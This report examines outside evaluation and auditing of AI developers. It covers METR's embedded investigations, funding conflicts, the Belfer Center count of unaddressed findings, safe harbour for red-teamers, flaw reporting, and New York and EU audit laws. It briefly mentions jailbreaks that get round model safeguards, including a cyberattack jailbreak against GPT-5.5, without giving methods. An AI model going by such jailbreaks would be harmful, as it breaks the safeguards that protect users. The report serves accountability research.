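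METR's two investigations support much of this argument. The investigators at OpenAI had to return twice to get a reasonably complete set of records, which someone already in the building could have asked for the same day. At Anthropic, METR found a difference between the public and private estimates that it could not have found by querying Claude through an API.

Access to recent unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Greenblatt, one of the OpenAI investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and thought that people inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time. But outsiders had no good way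 to tell whether these people were right or exaggerating their own achievements.

Deep access helps in these ways with certain questions, but that does not mean every audit needs an embedded team. In the controlled experiments on access, more queries helped a simple fairness audit more than a deeper look inside the model did.

### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, which makes Accenture a second-party auditor under the contract test, however the announcement describes it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) also points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. A damaging report could therefore hurt a product Accenture's own business relies on, as well as its relationship with a client.

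Anthropic concedes part of the objection. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or governments, but neither source exists yet, so it is paying directly for now. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its October announcement, it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess.

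METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it accepted free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in credits at OpenAI. The credits paid for analysis of OpenAI's own data, so they were not much like a fee, but they let the company influence how much analysis its investigators could do. METR also works under negotiated terms that include a redaction right, so it does not meet the strictest definition of a third-party auditor.

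An evaluator can also become too close to a company without taking its money. METR needs companies to invite it back. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims and conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for sharing so much during a live investigation.

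Their candour is admirable, but it confirms that the pressure exists. A reader can't tell which sentences it changed.

METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that the pressure has limits. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

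Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR reviewed those too, but it published both reviews and recommended that people read the original, so the public could see what the company had first submitted. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have settled for the corrected version.

Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May because other evidence suggested that the risk was very low. In November, it also agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. Neither review shows what would happen to the relationship if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

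### Finding enough independent people

The teams are small for the work they have to do. Three people at OpenAI had to use unreliable AI agents to get through the transcripts, and fewer than three full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic's entire research effort. The same few organisations also appear repeatedly. METR is now working with both companies, which helps it compare them, but any blind spot it has could affect both sets of findings.

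AI companies compete for people with these skills, and sometimes for the organisations that employ them. Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, believing it could be more valuable on its own, which counts in favour of its independence. But an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

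Placing expert evaluators inside a company does not ensure that others can check their work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Other researchers cannot repeat an assessment when they have neither its full data nor its full methods. A second team of evaluators could check the work by inspecting the same confidential records, without making trade secrets public.

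### When employees talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

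The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he responded that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These statements do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share confidential material, even with an evaluator it trusts, but it can also use such rules to punish employees for telling the evaluator too much. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI enforced them equally in other cases.

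The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, embedded evaluators have a problem even if OpenAI acted properly, because an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow may say nothing, and the evaluator will then not know what to ask. Apollo's terms, agreed the following month, let it report that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account, but that helps only if the employee gives one.

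### Access that a company can withdraw

OpenAI and Anthropic invited these evaluators in without being legally required to. OpenAI set the dates for the July investigation and chose which training run METR would assess under the November agreement. Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could see. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for acting without being forced to, but a company can usually withdraw access that it granted voluntarily.

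Anthropic has publicly promised that METR will publish its results, so customers, journalists and legislators would notice if the company withdrew access and the reports stopped. Subtler changes would be harder to spot, such as a narrower question for the next assessment or slower responses to requests for data. METR can partly protect itself by publishing its terms each time, as it did in both investigations, so that readers can compare them.

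Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety and only make it easier to verify. In practice, the company still decides what to do about their findings. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold in July, but the announced terms do not let it make the company respond.

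## What companies did with outside evaluators' findings

Most outside evaluators, like METR, cannot make a company act on their findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler for the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, examined what companies had done with such findings. Of 179 findings classed in the study as significant risks, 154 (86 percent) had no adequate public response from the company.

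### How the researchers counted

The four researchers started with 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down in two steps.

The researchers first looked for adverse findings. To qualify, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard, judged by frontier developers' published safety frameworks. A test in which a model failed to help with a weapon would not qualify, nor would a general remark about chatbots. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

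| Step | Findings |
|---|---:|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with an adequate public response | 25 |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. A promise to look into the problem would not count, nor would a detailed argument that the evaluator was wrong.

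Governments did not do much more than companies. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, and only one case involved binding action.

The researchers used the developers' own frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to object that they exaggerated the danger. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks between 8 percent (Cohere's) and 34 percent (Anthropic's), and found that vague commitments made it difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. Other researchers might therefore have classified different findings as hazards. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a finding that a chatbot writes weaker résumés for women would probably not be among the 211.

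Whether a mitigation is "proportionate" is also a judgement call. Casper has taken a public position on outside audits, as lead author of the paper that called black-box access insufficient and co-author of the proposals by Brundage and colleagues. This doesn't justify dismissing the count, but it would be useful for someone with different views to repeat the coding.

### Two findings and what followed

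Two cases reported elsewhere show how differently companies can react.

The first concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI has said publicly that it addressed an issue with GPT-5.5, and that its own external red-teaming confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But the government evaluators at UK AISI could not properly test whether the final version's safeguards worked, so readers have to rely on OpenAI and the testers it engaged for the claim that the fix works.

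In the second case, the company punished the tester. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the artist Reid Southen evaluated the image generator Midjourney. Southen and the writer Gary Marcus reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. The company also changed its terms of service to threaten penalties for such research, but the paper mentions no change to the image generator. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is one side's account.

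Safety frameworks do not cover copyright, so the Belfer Center's study would probably not count the Midjourney case. The GPT-5.5 case is closer to what the study measures, but whether it would count as a response depends on how specifically OpenAI described the fix and whether it credited the finding.

### The problem of silent fixes

The study puts companies that quietly repair a flaw in the same category as those that do nothing and those that announce the repair without mentioning the evaluator.

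| | Company publicly links a mitigation to the finding | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is gone** | Response | No response |
| **The flaw remains** | Response, if the mitigation looks adequate | No response |

The 86 percent therefore measures how often companies publicly account for what they did, and is little guide to how often they repaired the flaw. Assuming all 25 announced mitigations worked, companies repaired 14 percent of the 179 flaws if they silently fixed none of the other 154, 57 percent if they fixed half of them, and 100 percent if they fixed them all. The public record is compatible with all three figures, and the true share could be below 14 percent because some announced mitigations may have failed.

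The researchers find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This does not show that companies ignored 86 percent of the warnings.

Unannounced fixes are plausible for several reasons. Developers replace models often, and a new version may remove a flaw without anyone having worked on it. A detailed description of a fixed jailbreak could help attackers get around the fix. Company lawyers may also not want to say publicly that a product was dangerous until recently.

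Some findings never reach a published report. The Future of Life Institute (2025) says that in one set of external tests, Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators, who gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers. A study of published reports would miss flaws that companies fixed after private tests, as well as flaws they neither disclosed nor fixed, so the true repair rate could be higher or lower than the study's estimate.

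*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes much of this to the companies' control over the data, logs and model access that evaluators need.

A company can also have a good reason not to fix anything if the finding is wrong or does not apply to the product people use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation's design determines whether it can validly assess a frontier model, and notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A company might reasonably reject a result on such grounds. If it published its reasons, outsiders could judge them, which would also be a form of accountability, although the Belfer Center's definition does not include it.

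The missing responses are still harmful. A hospital that uses the model needs to know whether the flaw remains, and a rival developer may have the same flaw in its own product. If the company fixes the flaw without saying so, neither can learn from the fix.

### An audit that checked for repair

An older study of facial-analysis software retested products after an audit, a method that can detect silent fixes. The audit, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and showed that their software was much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' products again and found that they had released new versions with smaller accuracy gaps between groups. Companies that the first audit had not named had larger gaps.

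Raji and Buolamwini could measure the companies' products, so they did not need the companies to admit anything. The comparison with companies the audit had not named also helps to rule out the explanation that the whole industry was improving at the same pace. It does not do so completely, because there were only a few companies and they may have differed in other ways from the start.

*Actionable Auditing* measured whether the product improved, while the later Belfer Center study measured whether the company publicly said what it had changed and why. The first result seems encouraging and the second discouraging, but they are compatible, because IBM could have improved its product with a software update without publicly explaining the update.

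The older case was also easier because the auditors were checking one task with a known right answer, could run the same photographs through the new version, and had named three companies in the paper's results. A finding about a language model might be that, after some hours of effort, a tester got it to help plan a cyberattack. The tester cannot repeat that automatically, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone tries.

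Even a successful retest can mislead, because companies may fix only what auditors publicly test. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software had its smallest gaps in gender classification, a task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. Both had released updates after those results came out.

Sometimes a company both repairs a product and explains the change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that independent researchers found that Twitter's software for cropping pictures favoured white faces. Twitter's staff confirmed the finding, and the company publicly acknowledged the bias and stopped using the software for most image previews. This repair was unusually easy to verify because Twitter could remove the feature, and anyone with an account could see that the cropping had stopped.

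### Data that would settle the question

To separate repair from publicity, researchers would need to follow each finding after the evaluator handed it over. The most useful data would be:

- the date on which the company learned of the finding, and the version of the model it concerned;
- the company's internal record of who assessed it, what they decided and what they changed;
- a retest of the current version, with the original prompts and with new ones that probe the same weakness;
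- the same retest for similar flaws that nobody had reported.

If the original prompts stop working but the new ones still do, the company has blocked specific prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The unreported flaws serve as a comparison group, as the unnamed companies do in *Actionable Auditing*. Suppose 60 of 100 reported flaws disappear within a year, and so do 45 of 100 similar flaws that nobody reported. Reporting then accounts for about 15 of the 60 repairs, and the other 45 would probably have happened anyway.

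Companies hold the internal records and have reasons to keep them private, but they could show them to an embedded evaluator in confidence. The evaluator could then publish totals, such as how many findings the company had received, fixed, rejected or left open, without exposing any trade secrets. Retests require only access to the model and funding, not internal records.

There may be too few outside evaluators to follow up on their findings, since those paid to test a new model have little time to return to the previous one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had carried out 68 percent of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

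### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluation organisations with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The researchers conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms, modelled on those industries, for access to the system, the company's response, remediation, verification that the remedy works, and follow-up.

An audit of a US financial regulator shows how a report can record the response to its findings. In 2025 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) audited the programme through which the agency reviews the filings of more than 7,400 companies. The report (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2025) made three recommendations. It records that managers agreed with all three and proposed corrective actions with estimated dates, so readers can ask after those dates whether the agency took them.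 The SEC is a government agency with fewer trade secrets than OpenAI, but a company could use the same format.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects accounting firms, has a procedure for dealing with silent fixes. Its inspection report on Grant Thornton (PCAOB, 2026) has a public part on deficiencies in the firm's audits and an appendix with the firm's reply, minus anything confidential. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go in a separate part, which the regulator must by law keep secret unless the firm fails to address the criticisms to the regulator's satisfaction within 12 months.

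If a firm fixes its quality control by the deadline, there is no public record of the repair. Researchers who coded these inspections as the Belfer Center coded AI findings might record "no response" for a firm that had done everything asked of it. But unlike in the AI cases, someone with authority has checked the firm's work, and the firm knows what will happen if it misses the deadline. AI developers could have the same confidentiality if they accepted this kind of check.

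The comparison with regulators is somewhat unfair to AI evaluators, most of whom are academics or non-profits without legal powers. Inspectors of accounting firms also have settled rules to apply, while researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers of AI. The comparison shows which steps are missing from AI oversight, but not how many more flaws companies would fix if governments added them, since a procedure can exist without working well.

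### Protection for people who test

Midjourney's treatment of Southen points to an earlier obstacle. A researcher may lose an account or face a lawsuit for investigating a model. In the 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The companies' terms of service prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They say that enforcement was often lax. They also say that their evidence came from people who had gone ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone the rules had scared off.

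One of two proposed voluntary commitments is a *legal safe harbour*, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith. The promise would cover claims under two US laws, one on unauthorised access to computers and the other on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. Testing a model has led to legal accusations. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

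Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is harder, because a researcher's request for bomb-making instructions looks the same to a filter as a bomber's. The paper suggests two ways to tell them apart:

- **Review before testing.** A university or other trusted body approves researchers and gives them access through its own account with the company. If someone misuses that access, the company can trace it to the body that vouched for them.
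- **Review after a suspension.** The company offers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restores accounts that it suspended unfairly.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, delete any personal data they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on a person's conduct, which someone can examine afterwards, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it. They also insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, a decision Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. The commitments would not protect anyone from criminal charges, because only governments can do that.

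OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and widened its existing safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, although the paper calls the new wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter calling for such protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Many of them had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and some did pay for reports of security flaws, but few did much for safety research.

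On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives companies a ready-made legal text to adopt (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also exempts them, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would hinder the research.

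The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half. It has no appeals process for suspended accounts and names no independent judge of good faith. It also applies only to research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active, so someone who goes straight to a newspaper may have no protection.

Adoption of HackerOne's framework is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI chooses members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to publish a vulnerability without notice from the company, but says it supports their right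 to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

### Getting a report to the right company

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form run by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security threats, had 53. Most systems collected the model's name but not other details that a developer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the version and whether the person used the website, the API or another firm's product. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' forms existed.

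The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who finds one has to report it to each company on a different form. If only one company hears about it, the others may never find out. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

The proposed alternative is a single open-source form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the form asks only the questions relevant to the case. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a standard report and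 sends it to the developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects.

The researchers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several organisations that helped design the form have committed to connecting their systems to it. This commitment is useful, but it does not oblige them to answer the reports they receive. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

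By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, partly so that attackers cannot steal a central list of unrepaired flaws. A lasting public record exists only if the reporter also sends the report to a public database. Another researcher could then use the dated entry to test the model a year later and check whether the flaw was gone, even if the company never mentioned it.

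## Earlier audit laws: New York hiring tools and European platforms

Most of the audits and tests described so far took place because a company agreed to them or an outsider decided to run them. Two laws that began to apply in 2023 made audits compulsory, one for hiring software in New York City and the other for the largest online platforms in the EU. Lawmakers passed both before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they did not have chatbots in mind, but researchers have had time to study the results.

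### Which hiring tools New York covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. A tool can qualify if it uses statistics, machine learning or other AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone.

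The output must also replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The employer has to do one of three things:

- rely on the output alone;
- give it more weight than any other single factor;
- use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer who gives a tool's score 30 percent of the weight and an interview 35 percent may need no audit, while another who gives the same score more weight could need one. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

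The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still hires the auditor, so this is a second-party audit under the contract test.

### Working out an impact ratio

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The *impact ratio* compares each group with the most selected one:

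impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants. These are four of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
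| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule." Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the group's ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they give a reason and report the group's numbers. This rule makes statistical sense, but it would let an auditor leave out the lowest ratio in the city's own example.

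For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, the impact ratio is 1. Suppose the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 of them men. The tool has helped select 15 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.33, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

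Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the numbers and ratios for each group, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days in advance, but does not have to offer them another way to apply.

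Cen and Alur point out that the rules still leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as if they were looking for a job. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings, contacted the employers, and counted 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had posted a notice for applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

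This looks like widespread law-breaking, but a missing audit has several possible explanations. The employer may:

- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep it private;
- have posted the audit where the students could not find it.

Employers that appeared to give no notice may also have complied by sending it by post or email. The students would not have received it because they did not submit applications.

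Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that publish audits but cannot calculate what share of employers break the law, because they do not know how many the law covers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

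The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. But a missing audit would be just as hard to interpret there.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers may have been using fair tools, or they may have published only the favourable audits. They had a reason to be selective, because a low ratio could help someone who sued them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

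Interviews with auditors support the less flattering explanation. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Some interviewees also thought that many, if not most, tools on the market did not meet the four-fifths rule. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common either problem is, but the interviewees had seen unpublished audits.

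Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places its duties on employers, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports in its summary of the interviews that the researchers could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

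### Problems in the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city keeps no central repository, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53 percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

That figure is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because an audit may contain 20 ratios and counts toward the 53 percent if even one is low. The later study also covered a longer period and many more audits.

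The data behind the ratios were often poor. Employers may rely on an audit that pools applicants from several companies, so a reader may be unable to tell how the tool treats applicants to the company that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools appeared to share some results.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. About 16 percent of the reports did so, and in some cases the auditor used random numbers as the applicants' scores. A ratio based on random scores does not show how the tool treats real applicants.

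Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some people's race or sex was unknown, and the calculations left them out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from

40 / 120 = 33 percent, if the tool rejected all 20,

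to

60 / 120 = 50 percent, if it selected them all.

The ratio could then be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of missing people. Seventy percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group in question. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

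Some auditors still drew confident conclusions. One firm said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm recorded a failure.

### Weak enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the department had found one.

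The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. The Cornell students had faced much the same problem, although a regulator should be able to ask an employer how it uses a tool. The comptroller's 17 cases were only potential breaches.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

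### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an audit at least once a year of every online platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission publishes a list of these services, so anyone can check which ones lack an audit report, whereas nobody can do this for New York's employers. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reviewed the reports published in late 2025 and identified the two services whose reports were absent, Temu and XNXX.

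The company pays for the audit and chooses the auditor. It must also check that the auditor is capable and independent, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains. The auditor then judges whether the service meets all its obligations under the Act and gives a clear opinion. Some obligations are fairly specific, such as having a procedure for reports of illegal content, but others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, children, public health and fundamental rights.

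The company sends the audit report to the Commission and publishes it, but can remove confidential information from the public version. The report from X (2025) is 86 pages long and includes the auditor's test procedures, with their timing and results. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. This requirement covers much of what the Belfer Center's researchers found missing from the follow-up to AI evaluations. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 6 percent of their global annual turnover.

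Auditors have been willing to criticise the companies that pay them. Compact reports that in the first round, in 2024, all 19 audits except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services covered received negative opinions. But a negative conclusion may concern one obligation among many, so these figures do not measure how serious the problems were.

KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, found in its review of the 2024/2025 reports that auditors gave negative opinions most often on content moderation rules. Auditors also found problems with terms and conditions, procedures for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports. Regulators, meanwhile, were concentrating on systemic risk.

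*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviewed most of the first reports and found many of them "not very ambitious". Auditors left unjustified gaps and seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what users see. Some reports disclosed the benchmarks platforms had set for their own compliance. Publishing these benchmarks is useful, but a platform that chooses an easy one can pass without reducing much risk.

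### Accounting firms and independent researchers

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) attributes much of the audits' style to these firms' work on financial and sustainability reports. An accountant can check whether a company followed its procedure for assessing risk, but judging whether a recommender system harms teenagers takes different skills, and the auditor has no settled standard to apply.

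Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned of this before the first reports came out. They feared that traditional auditors would turn ambitious research methods into standard routines, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Large firms did dominate the first round, as they had expected. Holznagel's reading suggests that the audits were as shallow as they feared, but it does not show that other auditors would have done better under the same law and deadlines. The large firms have the staff to check dozens of obligations at a huge company every year, which few university groups could manage.

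*Addressing the regulatory gap* argues that researchers, journalists and civil society groups should audit these systems too. Compliance auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, while outsiders can look for harm directly, including harm that lawmakers did not foresee. Outsiders also don't risk losing a client if their findings are critical. But they need data that companies have often refused to share.

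The Digital Services Act partly solves this problem by letting approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. For example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. The paper calls for extending the right to more journalists and campaign groups, and criticises the EU's AI Act for not giving researchers comparable access.

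Independent researchers choose their own subjects, so they cannot replace a yearly check of every obligation. They could test the parts that the accounting firms have examined least, such as recommender systems.

### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. This made it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so no auditor has yet judged ChatGPT under these rules.

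It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if it does not, they expect the assessment to cover the underlying model, because the model affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them.

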